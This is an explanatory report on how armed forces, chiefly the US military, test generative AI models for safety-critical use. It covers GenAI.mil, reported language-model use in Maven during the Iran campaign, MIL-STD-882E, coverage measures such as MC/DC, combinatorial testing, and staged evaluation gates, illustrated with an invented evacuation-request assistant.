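# Operational acceptance testing for generative AI models in safety-critical military systems

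## What acceptance testing decides, and where armed forces use generative models

Acceptance testing determines whether a customer takes a system into use. Armed forces buy a lot of software that lives depend on, such as software that controls aircraft or aims missiles, and they have long-standing rules on what testers must examine, in what order, and who may refuse the product. Those rules were designed for programs whose behaviour engineers specified in advance. They are poorly suited to generative models, which are AI models that produce text, code, images or plans in response to a prompt. The US military has offered such models to its whole workforce since December 2025.

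Contract officers use "acceptance" more narrowly to mean the customer's formal acknowledgement that a delivery meets the contract. A military can sign for a delivery and still keep it out of service. Safety depends on the wider decision about whether people will start to rely on the system.

Several other activities inform that decision. Developers test their product, mostly in a laboratory, to check that each part meets the specification and fix any that doesn't. A later operational test covers the whole system, with representative users trying to do their jobs in realistic conditions. *Operational Testing*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's buyers, describes a demanding version of this test for software. Typical users perform operational tasks on the hardware and software that the military intends to deploy, over a realistic network, with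 the manuals, training and helpdesk already in place. A program that passes all its developer's tests can still fail the operational test, for example because a tired radio operator misreads the screen.

Security authorisation is a separate matter, though newcomers often mistake it for proof that a system works. Before software runs on a government network, an official must grant it an "authority to operate", which War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, describes as certification that the system is secure enough for that network. The reviewers look at who could break in and where data could leak. A program that invents grid references could therefore pass the review if it met the security requirements.

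### The parties

In the United States, a program manager runs the purchase, holds the budget and schedule, and works out which certifications the system needs. The developer, normally a company, builds the system. Each service's operational test agency plans and conducts the operational test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent office in the Pentagon, oversees the tests of programs on its oversight list. The Secretary of Defense cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025. A senior official called the milestone decision authority decides whether to move a program forward and, in the end, whether to field the system.

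DAU takes its description of these roles from an older Pentagon instruction, DoDI 5000.89. Under that instruction, an operational test of a listed program may not begin until DOT&E has approved the plan in writing. Before full production, DOT&E reports to the Secretary and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat. A contractor's staff may take part in the operational test only in the jobs they would do in combat, and a contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance.

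Generative models make it harder to say who the developer is. Usually one company builds the military application and another has trained the model inside it, using methods and data that it does not fully disclose. The program manager may have a contract with only the application's builder. War on the Rocks also criticizes the Pentagon for relying on benchmarks that vendors supply, which is in tension with a rule meant to keep vendors out of the evaluation.

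### A model and the system around it

The generative models in this report are mostly large language models. A large language model is a large set of numbers that its developer has adjusted, using a vast amount of text, until the model became good at predicting the next fragment of a passage. To answer a question, the model calculates how probable each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Most services make the pick partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. The procedure itself doesn't check statements against the world, and it produces fluent false statements, usually called "hallucinations", in the same way as true ones.

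The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, and the user's own words may be the smallest part of it. The developer's instructions come first and apply to every request, for example to use a certain format or decline certain subjects. The system may then add documents from a database that seem relevant, and the earlier part of the conversation. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore send the model quite different prompts, and users rarely see the whole prompt.

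An acceptance test has to cover the whole system a military fields, which includes the model, the retrieval software, the screen on which the answer appears, any automatic checks that block or flag an output, and the person who reads it. Each can fail separately. When the Pentagon introduced Google's Gemini, it praised a retrieval feature that ties answers to stored Google search results to reduce hallucination, but some service members objected that those same results could contaminate the answers, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. If they were right, even months of testing the model alone could miss the fault. Testing the model alone can also underrate a system, because a simple check on the output may make a mediocre model good enough for a narrow job.

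### GenAI.mil

Most American defense personnel encounter these models through GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 for a workforce of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was its first product. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude was also to be added, but the plan collapsed after Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes.

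Use of GenAI.mil has grown fast. The platform passed one million unique users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, which are versions of a model set up for one recurring task (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In late September, it was reported to have had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), whereas the earlier totals counted everyone who had ever logged on.

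Both of the August additions are accredited at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, wrote that ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing. This is security authorisation in the sense above, so it determines what data personnel may enter into the tool but not how far they should trust its output.

The gap hardly matters for much of what the armed forces do with GenAI.mil. Users have praised the platform for memos, slides and award packages, and officials have boasted of using it to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). But Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists further suggested uses, including coordinating disaster response at Northern Command and helping logisticians reconcile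 supply updates and draft transport requirements. These uses also produce documents, but trucks and rescue teams move according to them.

### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The Maven Smart System is a command-and-control platform from the data-analysis company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations, were using it by March 2026. NATO had acquired it a year earlier, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026).

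On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The head of US Central Command, which ran the American side of the campaign, put the total at over 13,500 strikes in 38 days (Cooper, 2026, *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services*).

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a March speech in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including which munitions to use. In a video that DefenseScoop covered the same month, Cooper said "advanced AI tools" had reduced tasks that took hours or days to seconds, and promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Neither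 man named a language model in the reported remarks.

The evidence that a language model took part comes from news reports, though several large news organisations have published them. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), written for Bloomberg, quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises a *Washington Post* account, which described Claude as embedded in Maven and the system as suggesting hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of importance. In October the BBC cited people familiar with the matter who said that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Prensa Libre carried that report in Spanish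 as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*.

In two statements, officials acknowledged that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's products, but neither statement ties Claude to a particular strike. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reported for *Fortune* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, spoke publicly in March of his alarm at how dependent the department might be on Anthropic. In October, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using the company's products.

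Reports place Claude inside Maven but disagree about what it did there. War on the Rocks reports that Claude, working through Maven, generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes this sort of description. It points out that Maven's functions for merging data and assessing damage are older than any large language model, and it describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps other components work together and makes no targeting recommendations of its own. The BBC's sources, cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, describe a role between these two, in which Claude and other language models received data from imagery and helped to identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. The reports support the claim that a language model was used somewhere between the raw intelligence and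 the officers who chose targets. They do not show how often an officer acted on the model's output unaltered, which a safety tester would most want to know.

### When a drafting tool becomes safety-critical

Military uses of generative models fall roughly into office work, decision support and direct control. In office work, someone reads the draft without time pressure, and a mistake causes embarrassment or loses money. In decision support, the output informs a choice with physical consequences, as in the reported uses of Maven. In direct control, the output would move a machine or release a weapon without a person's approval. The accounts of the Iran campaign describe no direct control, and Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets.

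A function is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people or destroy major equipment, so a model's category depends on how people use its output. A model that summarises messages for a weekly newsletter has no such function. It acquires one if a headquarters uses it to summarise messages from the front and begins to send ambulances based on the summaries. This change can happen overnight, without anyone changing the code or making a fielding decision.

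A strike on the campaign's first day shows how an outdated record can get through a process in which several people could have stopped it, whatever part AI played. A missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, and published counts of the dead range from 156 to 175. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but a fence was built between them some time between 2013 and 2016. According to Defense One, the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the military's planners did not catch the error. Klare says it is unclear whether AI contributed, and officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause.

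Somebody therefore has to measure how well a person's approval works as a safeguard. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told *Newsweek* that operators have very little time to review the material behind each target. The same article, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), quotes Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, who thinks the larger danger lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

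### An invented example: the evacuation assistant

The assistant in this example and all its figures are invented. In a large war, an evacuation headquarters receives about 500 radio reports a day from units with wounded soldiers. Speech-recognition software turns each report into text. A language model uses the transcript, standing instructions and a retrieved list of call signs and place names to draft an evacuation request. Real requests have more fields, but three matter here: the location of the pickup, the priority of the casualty and the hazards at the landing site. An operator compares the draft with the transcript, corrects it if necessary and approves it. The approved request goes to a dispatcher, who sends a helicopter.

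Although this software is nominally clerical, a wrong location, priority or hazard is a harmful error, meaning an output that could cause death, injury or major loss if someone acted on it. If the caller gives an easting (the east-west half of a grid reference) of 3847, in units of ten metres, and the draft has 8347, the helicopter flies to a point 45 kilometres away. An urgent casualty listed as routine may die waiting, and a routine one listed as urgent may take the aircraft from somebody else. Errors in the hazard field can be harder to spot. If the caller never mentioned enemy troops, the model may still write that the site is clear, because requests often contain that phrase. The operator then has to notice that a normal-looking line has no source in the transcript.

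An error counts as harmful even if the operator catches it, because the definition depends on what would happen if someone acted on the draft. A misspelt surname counts only if it could lead to blood of the wrong type being sent. If one draft in 1,000 contained a harmful error, the operators in this invented headquarters would face one every two days. If one in 100,000 did, they would face one about every 200 days, and could lose the habit of checking in between.

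## How test coverage is specified for conventional safety-critical software

Even a small program has more possible inputs than anyone could test, so engineers need a rule for when to stop testing. For safety-critical software, they first decide how much analysis and testing it needs, based on the harm it could do. They then measure test coverage, the share of requirements, code branches, combinations of conditions or other defined items that the tests exercise.

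### From severity to level of rigour

American military programs make the first decision with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E. The analysis starts from a hazard, a condition that could lead to a mishap such as an unintended death, an injury or the loss of equipment. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of the mishap with its probability. The Department of Defense considers this insufficient for software, because the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and historical data can't supply it. Most software is built for one application, so it lacks the thousands of predecessors with known failure rates that a pump has. Engineers therefore combine severity with how much control the software has.

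Severity has four categories, and the 2012 text defines each by its worst plausible result:

- Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of at least $100,000.
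- Negligible: anything smaller.

Environmental damage also counts, on a similar scale. The department applies the term "safety-critical" to the top two categories.

Control has five categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls hardware, and nobody can detect a fault and intervene in time.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls hardware but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or it displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent a mishap.
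3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. In both cases redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazard.
4. Influential: the software supplies information that operators use, but they need not act to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact.

The engineers then look up the software criticality index, a number from 1 (most demanding) to 5, in this matrix:

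| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, meaning the amount of analysis and testing the software must undergo. At index 1, the program must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety-specific testing. Index 2 omits the analysis of code, and index 3 omits the analysis of design as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

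A program may leave some of this work undone, but it must record the resulting risk. Missing work counts as a high risk at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the work or to prepare a formal assessment so that the proper authority can accept the risk. A user representative must also concur if the risk is high or serious.

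MIL-STD-882E appears to be still in force. In May 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited it in a supplement to its safety rules. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, an amendment of September 2023, as the current version. The briefing *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), from the Pentagon's engineering office, linked that amendment to the Defense Department's plan for reducing civilian harm. It also reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend revising the standard as MIL-STD-882F, cancelling it or adopting one from outside government.

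### The evacuation assistant with and without the operator

In the hypothetical evacuation headquarters, severity is easy to rate. If a caller mentions power lines beside the landing site and the draft request omits them, the helicopter may fly into them, which could kill the crew. The hazard is therefore catastrophic.

The control category is debatable. A program office might call the assistant influential because it only supplies information, but that category assumes that nobody has to act to avoid a mishap, and here the operator has to notice the omission and correct the draft. Suppose the pilot also radios the unit before landing and asks about obstacles. The program office counts the operator and the pilot as independent safeguards and chooses category 3, which gives index 2.

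Now suppose the headquarters removes the operator's approval to save time. Drafts go straight to the dispatcher, who has no transcript to compare them with. The pilot's call is the only safeguard left, so the assistant moves to category 2 and its index becomes 1. If pilots sometimes can't make the call, category 1 is more appropriate, but the index is still 1. In either case, the program must now analyse the code as well.

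A strict reviewer might have assigned index 1 from the start, because if the speech-recognition software missed the words "power lines", the transcript and the draft would agree and the operator would see no discrepancy. On this view, the operator does not protect against a misheard report, so removing the operator's approval would leave the index unchanged even though it would make the system more dangerous. The index also does not distinguish an operator who catches nearly every error from one who catches half of them.

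The Department of Defense ranks safety measures by effectiveness, which gives a further reason not to rely on the operator. Designs that eliminate the hazard rank highest, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank lowest. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on the lowest group alone. An instruction to compare each draft with the transcript is a procedure, so it belongs to that group. A program that highlights every hazard in the transcript missing from the draft would rank higher, as a warning device.

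If the company that trained the model keeps its design secret, the program office can't complete the design analysis that the level of rigour requires at index 2, and it must record a serious risk. At index 1, it must record a high risk.

### Coverage of requirements and of code

MIL-STD-882E requires "in-depth" testing at the higher indices without stating how deep, and refers readers to a joint American handbook and to AOP-52, NATO's guide to the safety of munitions software. Programs also borrow from other industries. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes the military standard for barely defining the measures suited to each level of risk, and explains how to use ISO 26262, an automotive safety standard, alongside it.

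The usual reference for aircraft is DO-178C, civil aviation's guide to airborne software, which military programs also use. It assigns software to levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the coverage rules of the previous edition, DO-178B, and DO-178C kept the measures described here.

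Testers begin by writing at least one test for each requirement, and the tests must include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. At levels A to D this applies to the high-level requirements, and at levels A to C it also applies to the detailed requirements from which programmers write the code. Requirements coverage is complete when every requirement has adequate tests.

Requirements-based tests can still leave code untested. The requirements may be incomplete or too general, and programmers nearly always add structure that nobody could have predicted from the specification. Some code may do things nobody asked for. Testers therefore run the tests again with a tool that records which parts of the code they execute. If some part never runs, the team has to find out why. A requirement may lack a test, or the code may serve no requirement.

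The guide doesn't allow testers to cover unexecuted code by reading it and writing a test that makes it run, though this may seem quicker. A tester who works from the code tends to treat whatever it produces as the expected answer, and so misses its mistakes. A test derived from the code also can't reveal a requirement that the programmers forgot to implement.

Statement coverage, which applies to levels A to C, requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues demonstrate its weakness with two lines of code. The first divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y is 0. The second adds 1 to z if z is 2 or y is greater than 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 executes both the division and the addition, so statement coverage is complete. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, this test would give the same result and so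 would not reveal the error.

Decision coverage, required for levels A and B, means that tests must make every decision come out both true and false. This is still weak for compound decisions. For "X or Y", a tester can set X to true and then to false while Y stays false. The decision comes out both ways, but both tests would give the same results if the programmer had left out Y.

### Modified condition/decision coverage, worked through

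Level A software must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Here the tests must show that each condition can change the result of the decision on its own. Consider a warning light that should come on if the aircraft is airborne (A) and either the fuel is low (B) or the engine is overheating (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough:

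| Test | A: airborne | B: low fuel | C: overheating | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | false | off |
| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | true | false | true | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the light changes, so A has an independent effect. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Showing the independent effect of every condition in a decision with n conditions takes at least n + 1 tests, so four is the minimum here. Testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

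The four tests catch many mistakes. If the programmer had written "A or (B or C)", the light would come on in test 2. If the programmer had written "A and (B and C)", it would stay off in test 1. But if the code turns the light on when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true, all four tests pass and a coverage tool reports full MC/DC. In flight, the light would stay off if the fuel was low and the engine was overheating at the same time. No minimal set of four tests includes that case, because B can change the result on its own only while C is false, and C can do so only while B is false.

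Engineers accept this gap because testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logical expressions in five level A aircraft units. The great majority had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, testing all combinations of 36 independent conditions would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests. In its software engineering handbook, NASA advises engineers to rewrite requirements to avoid compound conditions where possible, and to use MC/DC where testing every combination isn't practical.

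Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. The Department of Defense does not set one coverage requirement for all its software. Its *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) requires a program's test team to review the developer's code coverage. In its test strategy, each program sets its own criteria for moving software to the next stage.

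### Combinations of input values

Code coverage depends on how the programmers wrote the program. Combinatorial testing is based on the inputs instead, and covers every pair or triple of input values without running every full combination. The Department of Defense names it among the techniques that testers should use.

A radio with three switches, each with positions 0 and 1, has eight possible settings, but the four settings 000, 011, 101 and 110 are enough to test every pair of switch positions. For any two switches, these four tests include all four combinations of their positions. A set of tests with this property is called a covering array. If the radio fails only when the first switch is at 0 and the third is at 1, test 011 will reveal the failure.

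Covering small groups of inputs instead of every full combination saves more tests as the number of inputs increases. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs of ten possible values each, which gives 10²⁰ full combinations. Any two inputs have 100 combinations of values, and each test contains only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests. One tool covers them in 180. By the same reasoning, covering all triples takes at least 1,000 tests, and covering all groups of four takes at least 10,000. In practice, groups of four may need about 20,000 tests, which is feasible if software generates the tests and checks the results.

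This is worthwhile only if few failures depend on many inputs at once. A series of studies, mostly by Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and NASA, counted how many conditions had to be true at the same time to trigger each failure.

The medical-device study drew on 342 recalls of software-controlled devices over 15 years, of which 109 had records detailed enough to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 percent of the flaws behind those 109 recalls. Only three of the flaws needed more than two conditions to cause a failure, and the most complex needed four. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives a two-condition example, in which a device failed if its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

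Results for other kinds of software were less clear-cut. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. For a NASA spacecraft planner, pair testing found over 80 percent of the bugs in two categories but only about half of those in the engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system still in development. Across all the software they reviewed, no failure needed more than six conditions.

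They also found that failures in the two kinds of finished product they compared, medical devices and commercial operating systems, took fewer conditions to trigger than failures in software still under development. This was unexpected because testers and users should have already removed the easy bugs from a finished product, so its remaining failures ought to need rarer combinations. The medical manufacturers had sold products with faults that a modest set of tests could have found.

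NIST now calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that the maximum of six has held across thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they aren't guaranteed to find every defect.

The evidence supports the rule for programs with separate settings and a limited number of values, but it has gaps. More than two thirds of the medical recalls lacked the detail needed to include them, and the most complex failures may be the ones that people describe worst or cannot reproduce. Testers also have to divide continuous inputs, such as speed, into classes and assume that the program treats every value in a class alike. If they put a boundary in the wrong place, a test of every combination of classes can still miss a fault. Kuhn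 and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events, and call for studies of more kinds of system. They did not study language models. A prompt has no fixed list of settings, so testers would have to decide which of its features count as inputs before they could apply the method.

### What coverage takes for granted

Coverage is informative only if the software meets several conditions, and conventional programs usually meet them well enough that testers seldom mention them.

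Conventional safety-critical software has written requirements, which Hayhurst and colleagues describe as a finite list of behaviours, each of which testers can verify. An example is "The light comes on within one second". A requirement for the invented evacuation assistant could be that the draft must include every hazard the caller mentioned. One test would nominally cover that requirement, but callers can describe hazards in endless ways, and passing a test with "power lines" is weak evidence that the assistant would include "cables strung across the north end".

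In conventional software, the code that passed the tests is also the code that goes into service, and its decisions are visible in it. Programmers who change a line can repeat the tests that depend on it. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its numerical weights. The program that does the calculations is comparatively short and runs much the same instructions for every prompt. Processing a single evacuation report could execute nearly every statement, so a coverage tool might show close to 100 percent after one test. That figure would be accurate but practically useless, because a report about a broken ankle and one about a minefield run through the same lines.

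Testers also assume that the same input gives the same output. If a light came on in test 1, they expect it to come on again under the same conditions, so one pass is enough for that case. Ordinary software sometimes breaks this assumption, for example when the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Most services that run language models break it by design. A passed test then shows that the model can produce a correct draft from that report, but not how often it will.

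Finally, NIST notes that software testing normally requires an expected output for each test, which testers call the test oracle, though combinatorial methods can find many faults without a conventional one. The assistant's location field has a clear right answer if the caller gave a grid reference, but the priority field may not, since two experienced medics can disagree about whether a casualty is urgent. Until the medics agreed on how to mark the priority field, testing it would measure little, however many tests were run.

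### What full coverage has never proved

Even where all these assumptions hold, programs with full coverage can fail, because a line that works with the tested values may fail with others. In the 1990s, the warship USS *Yorktown* was disabled after someone entered a zero in a database field. The software divided by that number, and the ship's computer network crashed. A test with any other number in the field would have executed the same division and passed.

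The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 to a similar fault. Kuhn and colleagues recount that the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded that of the earlier Ariane 4, and the software failed to convert a number. A test at Ariane 4's speeds would have covered the conversion without revealing the problem. Both failures depended on a single condition, so combinatorial testing would have caught them only if the test values had included a zero or the higher speed.

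Test coverage can also miss failures that depend on the order and timing of events. Software on the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft failed after a complex series of events in which tasks blocked one another. Each task can pass its own tests, and those tests can execute every branch, without ever running the sequence in which the tasks block one another.

Coverage also can't show that the requirements are right. If the specification for the warning light had left out overheating, the programmers would have written "A and B", the testers would have tested that, and both measures would have reached 100 percent. An engineer who understands engines, or a pilot in an operational test, might notice the omission.

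A commander also cannot learn from a coverage figure how often the software will fail. A program with full MC/DC might fail once in ten missions or once in ten million, depending on which faults remain and how often real missions trigger them. To estimate that rate, testers need many trials that resemble actual use. Hayhurst and colleagues doubted that the statistical methods used for physical devices apply to software, and thought it "fraught with danger" to judge quality without testing every possible input. They saw this as one reason aviation relies on structural coverage.

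## How software moves through staged evaluation

An American military program collects many kinds of evidence, including code coverage, before its software reaches users. The Department of Defense sets out the order for collecting this evidence in DoDM 5000.96, its software test manual of December 2024. A companion manual (Department of Defense, 2024) covers AI-enabled systems but excludes generative AI.

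Software may pass through four environments. Programmers write it in the development environment and try out the assembled product in the test environment. It then moves to pre-production (also called staging), which should resemble the real setting, and finally to production, the live system. Before each move it must pass a control gate, a mandatory check with explicit criteria. Some gates automatically stop a build that fails a test, while others need a person's decision.

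### What "done" means

Many military teams now develop software in short rounds, each adding a small working improvement. They write each requirement as a user story, a sentence or two about what a particular user wants to do and why. Before coding starts, the team adds the conditions that the result must meet. A "definition of done" states those conditions for one handoff, so a program needs several. The program manager is responsible for them, and a joint team of testers checks that they cover what the operational test will examine.

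In the hypothetical evacuation headquarters, an operator might want the draft to include every hazard the caller mentioned, so that the pilot knows what is at the landing site. A good definition of done for this user story would let the assistant leave the test environment only if it lists every hazard mentioned, and adds none, in at least 396 of 400 reports that the developer has never seen. Requiring only that the hazard field contain text would be too weak, because the assistant could pass by writing "site clear" every time. The team has to state a rate because the assistant's drafts vary, and somebody has to explain why four failures are tolerable.

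### Scaling the tests to the risk

Before coding starts, the program manager and the intelligence community also carry out a mission-based risk assessment, which sets testing priorities. It covers more than the accidents that concern a safety engineer. For example, an enemy could ruin the mission by flooding the headquarters with fake casualty reports, even if every part of the software works as designed.

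The assessment also helps determine how much operational testing a release receives. The manual has no equivalent of the matrix in MIL-STD-882E, so each program must define its own levels in its test strategy.

Suppose the evacuation headquarters receives three releases in a month. The first corrects a spelling mistake on the help page, and the program runs only its automated tests. The second adds a field for blood type, so operators try it in staging first. The third removes the operator's approval step, and the program repeats the whole operational test. The number of changed lines would be a poor guide to how much testing each release needs, because one new sentence in the assistant's standing instructions changes the prompt behind every draft but could look as minor in a change log as the spelling correction.

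### The gates

The Department of Defense lists the tests and data for each phase in one long table, which comes down to six gates:

| Gate | Main evidence | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to coding | Definition of done, analysis of threats, mission-based risk assessment, test plans | Whoever the test strategy names | Developers start to code |
| Building to testing | Demonstrations to users, tests of small units of code, scans of source code and open-source components, list of components | Development team | The build enters the test environment |
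| Testing to pre-production | Functional and integration tests, security tests of the running software, first usability tests, an operational assessment | Product owner | The operations team receives the build in staging |
| Pre-production to production | Tests under heavy load, user acceptance tests, further usability and security tests, another operational assessment | Product owner or development team lead | The software enters the live environment |
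| Production to users | Operational test, attack-resistance tests, certification that it works with other systems | Program manager | People start to use it |
| Use to new version | Monitoring by operators, assessment of the software's value by its users and the program manager | Whoever the test strategy names | Findings shape the next release |

In an operational assessment, operational testers make an early check of whether users can complete a whole task. Regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something, are part of the evidence at the second, third and fourth gates.

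The entry for the move to production lists two possible decision-makers because the manual is inconsistent. One paragraph assigns the decision to the product owner, the team member who keeps the work in line with users' needs, and another assigns it to the development team lead. Each program must specify in its test strategy which of them decides. In either case, a member of the development effort approves the software at every gate from building to production.

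Much of the evidence can also come from tests run during development. If a contractor owns the "software factory", the set of tools and environments that produces the software, the contractor conducts most of the tests before pre-production and production, with support from operational testers. If the government owns the factory, a combined test effort usually conducts them. In both cases, operational testers run the operational assessments and the final operational test. They must also run independent tests whenever data from development is insufficient to judge how the system performs in realistic conditions. To help them judge this, contractors must deliver test results to a shared repository in near real time, and the program manager must secure access to the contractors' test tools and environments.

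These arrangements suit the code around a generative model better than the model itself. A scan of the evacuation assistant's source code may find a security flaw, but it can't detect the model's tendency to write "site clear". The list of components would be more useful if it also included the exact model version, the standing instructions and the edition of the place-name list, since a change to any of these can alter the drafts.

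Programs are also supposed to automate their tests as far as possible, using a test harness, software that feeds in test cases and records the results. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) concludes that a harness for generative AI needs more research, including on how to measure performance and how to balance results across tasks with competing objectives. The assistant has competing objectives because an instruction to report every possible hazard would reduce omissions but could also fill the drafts with false warnings that lead pilots to refuse safe landing sites.

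### How the purchase route changes the stages

The Pentagon buys through several routes, which it calls acquisition pathways. The software gates exist in all of them but feed different larger decisions.

On the major capability pathway, used for large programs such as ships and aircraft, software has to fit the hardware's design and schedule. Passing a software gate contributes to a later milestone decision about the whole weapon, and US law bars full-rate production before operational testing is complete. The middle tier pathway is faster. It allows under five years each for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, and the software's test results feed into an operational demonstration. For business systems, a program typically selects and modifies a commercial product, then obtains limited authority to proceed before full authority.

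The software pathway has a series of decisions rather than one large final event of this kind. The first concerns a minimum viable product, an early version that users try out and criticize. The second concerns a minimum viable capability release, the first version fit for the field, and further decisions follow for each later release. A continuous security authorisation can remove the need for a separate security approval for each release.

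Frequent releases strain operational testing because each test needs users. If the evacuation headquarters released a new version every month and took ten operators off duty for five days to test each one, it would lose 600 operator-days a year. The Department of Defense therefore lets testers reuse one test plan, shorten their reports and draw on results from development. The test strategy must still include mission scenarios in a realistic environment for each release. The department also wants operational testers to work alongside the developers "as resources allow", so that the testers see problems early.

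Testers must also check that the program can restore the previous version if a release goes wrong. For the assistant, that includes the model and instructions as well as the code. If an outside company hosts the model and has withdrawn the earlier version, the program can't restore it.

### Four kinds of testing for AI

The software manual's table has no row for testing a trained model. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) filled part of this gap in May 2024 with four frameworks for testing AI-enabled systems. According to CDAO (2024), they cover the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and its performance in real-world conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises them and stresses that they overlap.

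Model testing examines the trained model and its data. For the evacuation assistant, testers could give the language model perfect transcripts and check the drafts it writes. They would use reports that were not in its training data, since a model that does well on familiar examples may do badly on new ones.

System integration testing connects the model to the rest of the system. Parts that work alone can behave unexpectedly together, so CDAO recommends adding components gradually and testing often. The assistant's model might do well on transcripts that give grid references in digits, then fail because the real speech-recognition software writes them as words, such as "three eight four seven". CDAO's framework covers functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability.

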